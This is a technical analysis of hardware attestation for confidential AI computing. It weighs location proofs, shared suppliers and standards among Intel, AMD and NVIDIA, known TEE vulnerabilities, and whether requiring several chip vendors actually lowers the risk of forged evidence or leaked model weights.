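If the chips can't resist attackers with physical access, a relying party can require proof that the server is somewhere attackers don't have that access. An ordinary attestation identifies the software but not the location. Several methods add the location, but each requires the relying party to trust someone besides the chip makers.

| Method | What the verifier checks | Who else the relying party has to trust | CPUs supported |
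|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key | AMD issued the signing key to this cloud provider | The cloud provider | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner has signed a certificate for this platform | The owner | Intel |
| *TEE Anchor* | An organization has signed a certificate for this CPU | That organization | Intel, AMD |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared registry lists this CPU and its location | The members who inspect servers and vote on entries | Any with a readable chip identity |
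| Data Center Execution Assurance, rented CVM | The CVM matches a TPM that the cloud provider has certified | The cloud provider, including its virtual TPM | Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, whole server | As above, plus measurements of the hypervisor | The cloud provider for the building and TPM certificates, but not for the host's software | Intel |

#### Lists of approved processors

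In most of these methods, the organization that runs a server reads the CPU's unique identity from the vendor's signed data and either adds it to a list or signs a certificate for it. The verifier then compares that identity with the one in the attestation. In the *TEE Anchor* prototype, the extra check takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, and the organization can revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

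A list of accepted machines is effective against someone who steals a key from a server at home. Intel's certificate ties each PCK to the machine it came from, so a report forged with the stolen key identifies a machine that isn't on the list.

The list fails if the attacker gets to an approved server. A technician who installs DDRop in one can produce false reports with the right identity, and the verifier accepts them. The list also fails if someone extracts a server's keys during delivery, before registration, because the stolen keys become useful as soon as the organization approves that server. *TEE Anchor* puts this threat outside its scope but suggests resetting the platform's keys at installation.

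A verifier that uses a list should reject AMD reports in which the host has hidden the chip's identity. AMD's provider key removes the need for that identity, but AMD intends the key only for cloud providers.

An auditor could keep its own list, since *TEE Anchor* lets any organization issue certificates. The auditor would inspect the developer's servers and register their CPUs. But the certificate proves only that the auditor once approved the chip, not that the server is still in the same condition or place. The developer could open the server the next day, so the auditor would also need seals or repeated visits.

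The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, tries to provide some of this through a shared registry. It accepts several kinds of proof, including visits by members and radio tags that reveal tampering. New entries require a majority vote, which spreads trust over several organizations and prevents any single owner from approving its own hardware. This process makes registration slower and more expensive, and the relying party still depends on inspections it didn't witness.

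#### Data Center Execution Assurance

Data Center Execution Assurance is the TPM-based method from *Proof of Cloud*, the paper. Its stronger version works on a server that a customer rents whole:

1. When the server starts, the hardware measures the firmware, the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement that covers this key.
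3. The CVM puts a hash of the key in its CPU report.
4. The verifier checks the CPU report, the TPM signatures and the provider's certificate, then compares the startup measurements in the two sets of evidence.

The provider's certificate shows which machine is being attested, and the matching measurements and the hash tie the CVM to that machine. The comparison in the last step doesn't identify the machine, because two servers with the same software have the same measurements. The paper includes a formal proof that an attacker who controls the host's software can't combine evidence from two machines. The proof assumes that the cloud provider doesn't tamper with the hardware, that nobody tampered with it during delivery, and that the processor has no unknown flaws.

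Unlike a list, this method also shows the relying party which hypervisor the server is running. This matters because an owner on an approved list could still use a modified hypervisor to spy on CVMs. In principle, measurements of the host's firmware could also expose the altered firmware that Fabricked and Mior require. However, the method doesn't yet work on AMD because SEV-SNP has no runtime registers to compare with the TPM's.

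When a customer rents only a CVM, the provider runs the virtual TPM itself, so the relying party must trust the provider to be honest about its own evidence. *Proof of Cloud* defends this trust by arguing that a provider caught attacking its customers' servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a large public cloud and an ordinary customer, but less convincing if the weights are worth billions of dollars or a government orders the provider to cooperate. It also applies poorly to a single dishonest technician, who doesn't bear the company's losses.

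The TPM also brings risks. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack on TPM attestation that required no physical access, and notes a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM signature. The delay hardly matters for a check at startup. The extra chip also adds keys and firmware that have to work correctly.

None of these methods covers the GPUs, so the relying party has to infer their location from their binding to the CPU. If DDRop is used in an approved server, the binding fails along with the CPU report, and the verifier no longer has reliable evidence of where the GPUs are or which CVM controls them.

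## Suppliers and components that the vendors share

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each have their own root key, so someone who steals one company's key still can't sign as another. But the companies follow the same standards and buy from some of the same suppliers, so a flaw in something they share could weaken both the CPU and the GPU.

### Everyone the claim depends on

Suppose the company in the opening case rents a server with an Intel or AMD processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Its decision to release the key depends on at least these parties:

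| Party | What it supplies | What a failure could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | CPU, microcode, security firmware, signing keys, certificates, revocation lists | CPU report, and with it the binding to the GPU |
| NVIDIA | GPU, firmware, driver, signing keys, certificates, reference values | GPU report |
| Microchip, on some GPU boards | Chip that checks the GPU's first firmware | Neither report by itself |
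| Server maker and its suppliers | Motherboard firmware, management controller | Neither signature, but attacks such as Fabricked start here |
| Cloud operator | Virtual firmware, often the virtual TPM, the building | The guest's part of the CPU evidence, physical security |
| Authors of the guest software | Kernel, GPU check, program that runs the model | Binding, secrecy of the data |
| Verifier | Verdict on the evidence | The result for every chip it checks |
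| Key broker | Release of the key | Neither report, but it can give the key away |
| Chip foundries | Manufacture of the chips | One report or both |

NVIDIA appears once in the table, but it runs a verification service, supplies the reference values, and runs NVIDIA Device Identity Services, a public website that supplies the certificates for attestation. Running a separate GPU verifier therefore protects a relying party from a mistake in NVIDIA's verification service but not from a bad reference value.

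The server maker is easy to overlook because its parts don't sign either report. Neither a TDX quote nor a GPU report includes a measurement of the management controller, the small computer that lets an operator run the server remotely. Cisco lists separate hardware roots of trust on its servers' mainboards, management controllers and add-in cards. NVIDIA advises cloud operators to use secure and measured boot on every processor that runs an operating system, including management controllers and data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors.

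Confidential computing already treats the management controller as hostile. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can use the controller to change the GPU's settings, and can also replace the firmware stored on the card. Either change should make the GPU fail its check. The motherboard's firmware is a more serious weakness on AMD, because Fabricked used altered firmware to produce false CPU reports.

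Outside confidential mode, nothing guarantees that such a change will be detected. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a joint demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium in which a compromise of the infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium sells tools to check this kind of firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

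The company also has to agree with the operator on what the server may run. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys, without necessarily showing each other their source code. It also allows for source review or an outside audit of code that handles customers' data.

### Parts that could sit in both halves

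A defect in the Microchip controller on some H100 boards shouldn't be enough to forge a GPU report. The GPU also checks its own firmware at startup, and NVIDIA's engineers explain in ACM Queue that the H100's protection is anchored in a root of trust on the chip. An attacker who defeated the controller would remove only one of two checks and would still lack the GPU's signing key. If the server maker used the same type of controller to guard the motherboard's firmware, the defect could also help an attacker install altered firmware there, but the CPU's signing key would remain inside the CPU.

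Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors, could link the vendors more closely. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. The SEV-SNP and H100 reports come from AMD's and NVIDIA's own security engines, so a Caliptra flaw wouldn't affect them. If a later AMD processor and a later NVIDIA GPU both relied on Caliptra for their identity keys, one flaw in the shared design could expose both. Outsiders can at least inspect that design, unlike most of NVIDIA's firmware.

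A bug in shared software could compromise the connection between the CPU and GPU even if both hardware reports are genuine. NVIDIA's open-source driver includes a copy of libspdm, an open-source library that implements SPDM. A serious bug in libspdm could let the guest accept a false GPU or agree on keys that an attacker knows. Under TDISP, the CPU's security manager also uses SPDM. If its maker built it on libspdm too, the bug could affect the CPU's check of the device as well as the guest's.

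Pairing NVIDIA GPUs with Intel CPUs gives a relying party more separation in manufacturing than pairing them with AMD CPUs. TSMC makes NVIDIA's data center GPUs and the chips that contain the cores of AMD's current server processors, while Intel makes the compute chips of its Xeons in its own factories. If TSMC altered a design or learned keys during production, it could in principle affect both the CPU and GPU attestation reports from an AMD server with NVIDIA GPUs, but only the GPU report from an Intel server. There is no public evidence that TSMC has done either, and a hidden change would have to get past the designers' own tests.

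Both halves also have roots in copy protection. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Intel designed SGX mainly for uses such as protecting films on a desktop PC, where the attacker is the machine's owner and no other customers share the processor. NVIDIA's GPUs had a protected region for decoded video, and an engine that read from it could write only to that region or to the display. The compute protected region in confidential mode applies a similar rule to AI workloads. This shared history weakens the assumption that the two companies must have approached the problem differently, though it doesn't mean that an attack on one would work on the other.

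### Flaws in the PCIe encryption standard

In December 2025, both CPU makers turned out to have inherited the same mistakes from a standard. PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is the link encryption that TDISP relies on. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025), an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, names the specification itself as the affected product. The standard's authors had left gaps that allowed three problems:

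- **CVE-2025-9612:** an attacker on the bus can replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, because the standard gave too little guidance on packet order and unique tags.
- **CVE-2025-9613:** the reply to one request can reach the wrong security context, because two requests can end up with the same tag.
- **CVE-2025-9614:** when a device moves to a new owner, writes left over from the previous owner can still take effect.

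AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* warns that the last of these could lead to unintended data access across trusted domains. This risk applies to a rented GPU, which an operator may reassign from one CVM to another.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the affected products include Intel's Xeon 6 processors with performance cores and AMD's EPYC 9005 series. Both are recent server lines, so a customer couldn't have avoided the problem by switching from one company to the other. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* credits Intel employees with the discovery. Sarvepalli (2025), writing for the CERT Coordination Center, says both companies were notified on 2 September, three months before publication. AMD had the flaw because it shares the standard with Intel, but for the same reason it benefited from Intel's research.

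The remedy is Erratum #1, a correction to the standard that manufacturers have to apply in their products. Sarvepalli tells users to install firmware updates from their suppliers. When AMD published its bulletin, it was still waiting for details from the standards group.

All three flaws have low severity scores, 3.0 out of 10 on the older scale and 1.8 on the newer one. Intel says the attack is highly complex and requires privileged local access. On an ordinary server, the access requirement makes the flaws less worrying, because an attacker with such access could do worse things. But a CVM is supposed to withstand this attacker, so the scores understate the flaws' importance to confidential computing, even if the attack is hard to carry out.

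These defects threaten the link between the CPU and the GPU but leave both chips' reports accurate. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs behind Intel or AMD processors are currently unaffected because they use staging buffers instead of IDE. Once a server uses TDISP, its relying party should require firmware that includes the correction.

### Failures of vendors' keys and signatures

Microcode controls how a processor carries out instructions, and the processor is supposed to load only microcode updates that its maker has signed. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's signature check relied on an insecure hash function (CVE-2024-56161). Someone with administrator rights on the host could forge an update that the processor would accept as AMD's. Unmitigated Risk lists the flaw as one that let an attacker load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

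The flaw affected EPYC server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. AMD released microcode that fixes the check, and new SEV firmware for some platforms. After the operator installs the update and restarts the server, a guest can confirm the fix from its attestation report, so a relying party that sets minimum firmware versions can refuse an unpatched machine. An attacker could use the flaw to undermine the CPU report and everything tied to it, but not to sign as NVIDIA.

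In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted Intel's SGX Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor, after gaining the ability to run arbitrary microcode on it. Intel can't patch this because the key is in the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake is a family of low-power PC processors without TDX, so the extracted key doesn't let anyone forge a report from a Xeon server. But NVIDIA's GPU attestation also starts from a fused key that software supposedly can't read, and Ermolov's result shows that such protection can fail years after a chip goes on sale.

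A chip maker's assessment of a platform can be wrong even when the attestation keys are sound. In 2022, some Intel platforms kept their trusted attestation status for months after researchers had disclosed SGX vulnerabilities that affected them. A second verifier wouldn't have helped if it used the same status table from Intel. The relying party would have needed its own rule, such as requiring a minimum firmware date or rejecting platforms affected by particular advisories.

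No outside party has shown that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA deliberately weakened its attestation. However, in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a Hopper-generation GPU made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no technical evidence at the time, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors or remote off switches.

Attestation can't settle a dispute over whether a vendor put a back door in its own product. If NVIDIA put one in its firmware, the firmware would still carry NVIDIA's signature and match NVIDIA's reference values, so it would pass every check in a relying party's policy. The same is true of Intel and AMD. Finding such a back door would require people to examine the firmware and the chip.

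### One company for the whole rack

In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, the customer no longer needs Intel or AMD, because NVIDIA designs the Vera CPUs as well as the GPUs, switches and network chips. Its previous CPU, Grace, couldn't have filled this role, since NVIDIA's comparison of the two CPUs lists confidential computing as supported only on Vera.

The design removes one company from the list of parties above, along with its microcode, signing keys and revocation service. A key stolen from an Intel server could not be used to imitate a Vera CPU. The connection inside the rack also changes. Vera and Rubin share one address space over NVLink-C2C, a direct link between the chips that carries 1.8 terabytes per second. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink network.

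Binding also becomes a problem for one company instead of two. NVIDIA controls both report formats, so it could have each Vera CPU sign a list of the GPUs attached to it. Using one maker doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an operator with two racks could still try to mix their evidence, and every signature would be genuine. A relying party should check whether the signed evidence identifies the connections between the chips, rather than rely on the phrase "unified security domain".

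NVIDIA also becomes responsible for nearly everything else. If its CPU and GPU certificates lead to one root key, someone who stole that key could forge certificates for every CPU and GPU in a fake rack. NVIDIA would supply the reference values for both kinds of chip. According to NVIDIA, a BlueField-4 DPU on these racks controls all network traffic to and from each compute node. The cloud operator runs its software on that DPU, and the tenant can't see or change the network settings. Data that leaves the node still needs its own encryption because the operator decides where it goes.

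It is unclear how well Vera resists physical attacks. Its main memory comes on small removable modules, which NVIDIA recommends for easier servicing. The interposers in TEE.fail and DDRop were built for a different type of memory and wouldn't fit, but removable modules could make it easier for an attacker to insert one that does. Vera's resistance would then depend on whether its encryption hides repeated data and detects old data. Intel's and AMD's encryption does neither, and if Vera's has the same weaknesses, switching to it wouldn't protect against these attacks.

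### What is shipping and how it is attested

Vera Rubin hardware has reached customers. NVIDIA says server makers are shipping systems while production increases, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported an autumn 2026 launch. Oracle and CoreWeave were among the first cloud providers to start up NVL72 racks for testing, according to Wccftech's *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*.

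Delivering a rack doesn't by itself give customers a confidential service they can check. CoreWeave said in October 2026 that it "intends" to support confidential computing, starting with selected bare metal machines. Its announcement names the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU system due in its cloud in the fourth quarter. One version of that system uses x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, so the CPUs and GPUs in a Rubin system don't always come from the same company.

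Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put confidential computing into production on B200 systems with Intel TDX. It uses encrypted NVLink and has Intel Trust Authority attest both the CPU and the GPUs. Corvex is describing its own product, but it names the processor, GPU and verifier, so customers have specific claims to test.

NVIDIA promises attestation rooted in the hardware for Vera Rubin. A customer would need to know which chips sign evidence and how a verifier combines it. If each of the 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs signs separately, one rack produces 108 reports, not counting those from switches and network cards. A single summary from NVIDIA would be easier to use, but the customer would have to trust NVIDIA's account of its own hardware without any evidence to check it against.

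### Confidential bare metal

Many large AI clusters use Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which pair Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs. Because Grace doesn't support confidential computing, these racks can't protect a CVM from its host the way TDX and SEV-SNP do. NVIDIA announced another option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that this option lets developers run models on dedicated servers that someone else owns, and that NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 at the same time.

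"Bare metal" means that the tenant rents the whole machine and runs its own software on it without the provider's hypervisor. Because the tenant controls the host's software, it doesn't need protection from the host as long as the provider can't regain access. NVIDIA places the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary while the machine is running, but keeps the tenant's host software and administrators inside it.

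That asks a good deal of the tenant:

- It has to rent dedicated machines, because another customer can't share a host that the tenant controls.
- It has to secure and update the operating system, drivers and any hypervisor it installs. A break-in at that level exposes the model, whereas a CVM is designed to survive a compromised host.
- It has to verify the machine itself before loading any secrets. The provider had the server first and may still run its management controller and DPU.
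- It has to control its own administrators, since the hardware no longer protects the model from them.

A large AI developer may find this acceptable, because its staff can already access its weights and it mainly wants to exclude the cloud provider. But a tenant shouldn't assume that Grace encrypts its memory against a technician with a probe, so it should keep unencrypted weights in GPU memory as far as possible. The x86 and Vera systems can encrypt CPU memory, though with the weaknesses already known on Intel and AMD.

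The tenant's customers get a different level of protection. Jiemian News reports that the AI company Cohere plans to use the new mode in its Model Vault service, and that Google Cloud is adding support on machines with GB300 NVL72 racks. If Cohere is the tenant, its host software and administrators are inside the trust boundary, so a business that sends it confidential documents may be protected from the cloud provider but still has to trust Cohere.

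The mode suits an auditor least of all, because the developer whose claim the auditor wants to test controls everything that runs on the rented bare metal cluster after startup. Genuine GPU reports would show which chips the developer had and that they were in confidential mode. To learn what ran on them, the auditor would need startup measurements of the host, an approved host system that keeps its own log, and a reason to believe that the developer's administrators couldn't change that log.

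## Whether requiring several vendors lowers the risk

A second vendor lowers the risk only if an attacker has to defeat both vendors' protections to succeed. Whether that is so depends on what the relying party, such as a company or an auditor, wants to verify. It might be that the data stayed secret, that the stated code ran, or that a genuine GPU did the work, and the same failure can affect each claim differently.

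### What a single break can defeat

Suppose "breaking" a chip means being able to read the data it protects and forge its report. Real attacks don't always achieve both. For example, TEE.fail exposed secrets on AMD processors without producing false AMD reports.

Secrecy fails if either chip breaks, because the weights are unencrypted inside both.

The claim about code depends mainly on the CPU, whose report identifies the software. Compromising the GPU doesn't change the CPU's measurements, but a compromised GPU could return false results to a CVM running the right program. An auditor who wants to know that a model came from that program therefore depends on both chips.

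An attacker who breaks either chip can also defeat the claim about the GPU. After breaking the CPU, the attacker can borrow a GPU report, as in TEE.fail. If the GPU is broken, the operator could connect an imitation GPU to a properly protected CVM, and the imitation would pass the guest's check because it could sign as NVIDIA's hardware.

An attacker needs to break both vendors' attestation only to fake a whole server without access to any real confidential GPU. Getting access is a weak obstacle, since cloud companies rent these GPUs out. However, while a developer with a stolen CPU key could misdescribe what 1,024 GPUs did, they couldn't present 1,024 different GPU identities without access to that many GPUs or a way to forge NVIDIA's reports.

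### The arithmetic

Some security engineers object to putting probabilities on attacks, because attackers act deliberately. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) answer in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* that probabilities help people reason about uncertainty even though they don't remove it. The figures below are invented to show how the risks combine and aren't estimates for any product.

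Let the chance of a CPU break be 0.10 and the chance of a GPU break be 0.05. If the two are independent and either one is enough, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145

If the attacker needs both, it is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

Compared with relying on the CPU alone, the second chip therefore either raises the risk by almost half or cuts it to a twentieth.

Now suppose that one cause, such as a flaw in a shared standard, has a 0.02 chance of breaking both chips, and that the figures of 0.10 and 0.05 already include it. The chance that each chip breaks for reasons of its own is

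CPU: 1 − 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.0816

GPU: 1 − 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.0306

An attacker who needs both breaks can get them from the common cause or, if that doesn't occur, from two separate ones:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 × 0.0306 = 0.022

This is more than four times the figure for independent breaks, and the shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Halving the GPU's total chance of a break to 0.025 would reduce the result only to 0.020, while removing the shared flaw would reduce it far more.

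When either break alone is enough to expose the data, a common cause slightly lowers the risk, from 0.145 to 0.128, because the two failures overlap more often. Independence between the vendors therefore doesn't help keep data secret.

| Claim | CPU break alone | GPU break alone | Illustrative chance of failure, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stayed secret | Defeats it | Defeats it | 0.145 |
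| Stated code started in the CVM | Defeats it | No effect | 0.10 |
| Result came from the stated code | Defeats it | Defeats it | 0.145 |
| Genuine GPU did the work, and the attacker can borrow a GPU report | Defeats it | Defeats it | 0.145 |
| Genuine GPU did the work, and the attacker can't borrow one | Not enough | Defeats it | 0.05 |

None of today's claims gets the 0.005 that people might expect from two vendors.

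### Why two signatures are not two obstacles

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs the more demanding Apple Intelligence requests, is a prominent example of the idea that two roots of trust are safer than one. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centers that uses Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data, Apple roots software attestation in at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) takes this to mean that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone wouldn't break the chain of verification. Apple's wording is narrower and doesn't name the vendors.

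Applied to a CPU and a GPU, the argument runs as follows:

1. The relying party accepts a server only if both vendors' signatures are valid.
2. An attacker can get a signature that supports a false claim only by breaking the vendor's chip or key.
3. Breaking one vendor's protection doesn't make it easier to break the other's.
4. The attacker therefore has to break both.

A strict policy can make premise 1 true. Premise 3 is partly true, since the vendors have separate root keys but share some standards and suppliers. The argument fails at premise 2 because, as Chuang and colleagues showed, an attacker can support a false claim with a truthful report from a GPU in another computer.

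Premise 2 can hold if a truthful report from the second root would expose a false one from the first. If an operator forges a CPU report for an approved program while running a different one, the GPU's report would be the same whichever program is running. A physical TPM that had measured the program separately would report a hash that doesn't match the approved program, so the operator would have to defeat the TPM too. Shang and colleagues use this approach in CCxTrust, where the CPU and the TPM take measurements independently, but they leave side-channel attacks on the CPU's TEE out of their threat model. A virtual TPM inside the CVM would add much less, because anyone who broke the CPU could also reach the TPM's keys.

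Apple may intend something similar, with two vendors vouching for the same software. That would strengthen the claim about code, but a user's data would still pass through an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, either of which could leak it. Apple addresses that risk in other ways, by keeping an append-only ledger of the hardware, putting the attested keys in a separate CVM, and not relying solely on confidential computing to stop attackers with privileged access to the host.

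### The case for checking the GPU anyway

The 0.10 figure is for a job that runs on the CPU alone, but a large model needs a GPU. If nobody checks that GPU, the chance that a dishonest operator could read the weights is close to 1. So although 0.10 is lower than 0.145, a relying party is not better off without GPU attestation.

Without confidential mode, the link to the GPU is also exposed. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by watching traffic on memory and PCIe buses. To defeat composite attestation, an operator has to find a flaw or extract a key, which most administrators can't do. That is a large improvement, even though the claim still depends on both chips.

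Secrecy isn't a good reason to buy the two chips from different companies. If one company made both, and each chip was as secure as before, more of their flaws would probably overlap, so the illustrative risk to secrecy would fall from 0.145 toward 0.10. A buyer might still prefer two companies for other reasons, such as price or bargaining power.

### Chains and true redundancy

A CPU and a GPU form a chain because each does a different part of the job. In a redundant system, several machines do the same job, so one can expose or make up for a failure in another.

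Redundancy can make forgery harder but eavesdropping easier. Gashi and colleagues studied a motor controller that sends each signal over three encrypted channels and accepts the majority. An attacker has to find two keys to forge a signal but only one to read it. If each key had an independent 0.05 chance of exposure, the chance of forgery would be about 0.007 and the chance of eavesdropping would be 0.143. They found that using a different encryption scheme or implementation on each channel involves a trade-off between these two risks, but judged such diversity generally desirable for highly critical uses.

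The same trade-off applies to TEEs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that when several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. But if they all hold the secret, any one of them can leak it.

### Signal's split secret

The messaging service Signal designed SVR3 to let users who have lost their phones recover an encryption key with a PIN. According to *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024), SVR3 splits the secret used for recovery across three kinds of TEE in three clouds: Intel SGX at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP at Google, and Nitro at Amazon. The number of PIN guesses is limited, and an attacker has to compromise all three kinds of TEE to get around that limit. If each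 had an independent 0.10 chance of failure, the chance of all three failing would be 0.001.

The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds, about 30 percent of which is spent on attestation. The larger drawback is reduced availability, because recovery needs all three systems and an outage at any one of them stops it. Signal accepts this and says it would rather lose a secret than leak it.

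It is unclear how much of SVR3 is now in use. By 2024, Connell and colleagues had deployed an initial version to millions of users and were still rolling out the full system. Signal's release notes from July 2025 still list new enclaves for its predecessor, SVR2.

The design assumes that nobody is likely to have a working attack on all three TEEs before Signal can replace the vulnerable ones. TEE.fail weakens this assumption because it works on both Intel and AMD hardware, and neither company plans a fix. According to the post from Ritual's employee, Nitro has no memory encryption and so doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. An attacker would still have to get into three companies' data centers, so the separate locations may protect users as much as the separate chip designs do.

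Training can't easily work this way, because a GPU needs unencrypted weights to compute. Cryptographic methods can compute on split data, but according to the same post, they increase latency and network traffic and reduce throughput. A company could more easily split its decryption key between two brokers, one on an Intel server and one on an AMD server. Breaking one broker would then not be enough to get the key. This protection ends once the training server has combined the two parts.

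### Repeating part of a training run

An auditor who wants to check code rather than protect secrets could have a second vendor's machine repeat some of the work. If the developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the procedure is fairly simple:

1. The developer trains on servers with Intel CPUs and sends the auditor each log entry as the run proceeds.
2. The auditor picks segments at random after the developer has committed to the entries.
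3. A server with an AMD CPU, run by someone else, loads the starting checkpoint, code and data for each chosen segment and repeats the training.
4. The auditor compares the new checkpoint with the one in the log.

In this case, a second machine can expose a lie about which program ran. A developer who forges an Intel report can name any program in it, but must also supply checkpoints that match what that program would have produced.

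Repeating a tenth of the run would add roughly a tenth to the computing bill, plus the cost of moving checkpoints and data. If 5 of 100 segments were false, repeating 10 at random would have a 42 percent chance of catching at least one, and repeating 30 would have an 84 percent chance. If every segment were false, repeating any one of them would reveal the problem. No trial of this method across Intel and AMD hosts appears to have been published, so its practical cost is unknown.

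The two checkpoints may also differ even when the developer is honest. GPUs round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The auditor has to make both machines use the same order or accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

The bigger gap is that both servers have NVIDIA GPUs. Suppose the Intel and AMD CPUs each have an independent 0.10 chance of a break, while a flaw with a chance of 0.05 would affect the GPUs in both servers. In the worst case, where the GPU flaw produces the same false result on both, the chance that a false result passes is

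1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.06

This is a clear improvement on 0.145, but NVIDIA accounts for most of what remains. An accelerator from another company would cover that gap, though rounding differences would make the results harder to compare. The second server also gives the weights another place to leak from:

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.23

An auditor might accept that exchange, but a company whose main concern is keeping its weights secret should not.

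### Do different designers make different mistakes?

All the figures for redundancy depend on how often different vendors fail together. Software engineers have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method works best when the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the rest were correct more than 99 percent of the time.

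But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and limited precision made their answers wrong in borderline cases.

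Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, blamed the result on a casual development process and inadequate testing, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the UCLA work hadn't tested independence. A later NASA study with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one Avizienis recommended, did test independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

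Diversity reduced failures in both studies. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three. In the NASA study, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. Knight and Leveson objected to calculations that overstate the benefit by assuming that programs fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases.

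These experiments used random inputs, while an attacker searches for a case that defeats every version, so shared flaws are likely to matter more in security than the averages suggest. A handful of published attacks is also too few to replace the illustrative 0.02 with a reliable measurement. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

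Intel and AMD both chose deterministic memory encryption, which closely parallels the students' shared mistakes. Their servers can check each other's work, but they share this weakness. A CPU and an H100 have less in common, but an attacker needs to break only one of them, so their independence doesn't help.

### Which attackers a second vendor stops

The answer also depends on the attacker. A remote attacker usually gets in through the guest software, which may have the same bug on every vendor's hardware. A state may be able to compel a company or tamper with its products. The Ritual employee speculates in their post that a government could order a CPU maker to disclose the keys for individual machines. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so choosing two of them gives little protection from the US government.

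The first column of verdicts compares a server whose CPU and GPU come from different companies with one whose equally secure chips both come from the same company. The other two columns compare redundancy with using one server.

| Adversary | Different CPU and GPU makers in one server | Work repeated on another CPU maker's server, run by someone else | Secret split across several makers' servers |
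|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker using a bug in the guest software | Neutral | Neutral for code if both servers have the bug; hurts secrecy | Neutral if every server has the bug; otherwise helps |
| Insider at one cloud provider | Neutral for code; hurts secrecy slightly | Helps with code; hurts secrecy | Helps if other providers hold some of the shares |
| Owner of the hardware | Neutral for code and the GPU claim; hurts secrecy slightly | Helps with code; hurts secrecy | Helps if other owners hold some of the shares |
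| State with supply-chain access | Neutral for code; hurts secrecy if it can reach either maker, neutral if it can reach both | Helps with code unless it can reach both CPU makers or NVIDIA; hurts secrecy | Helps unless it can reach enough makers or operators to recover the secret |
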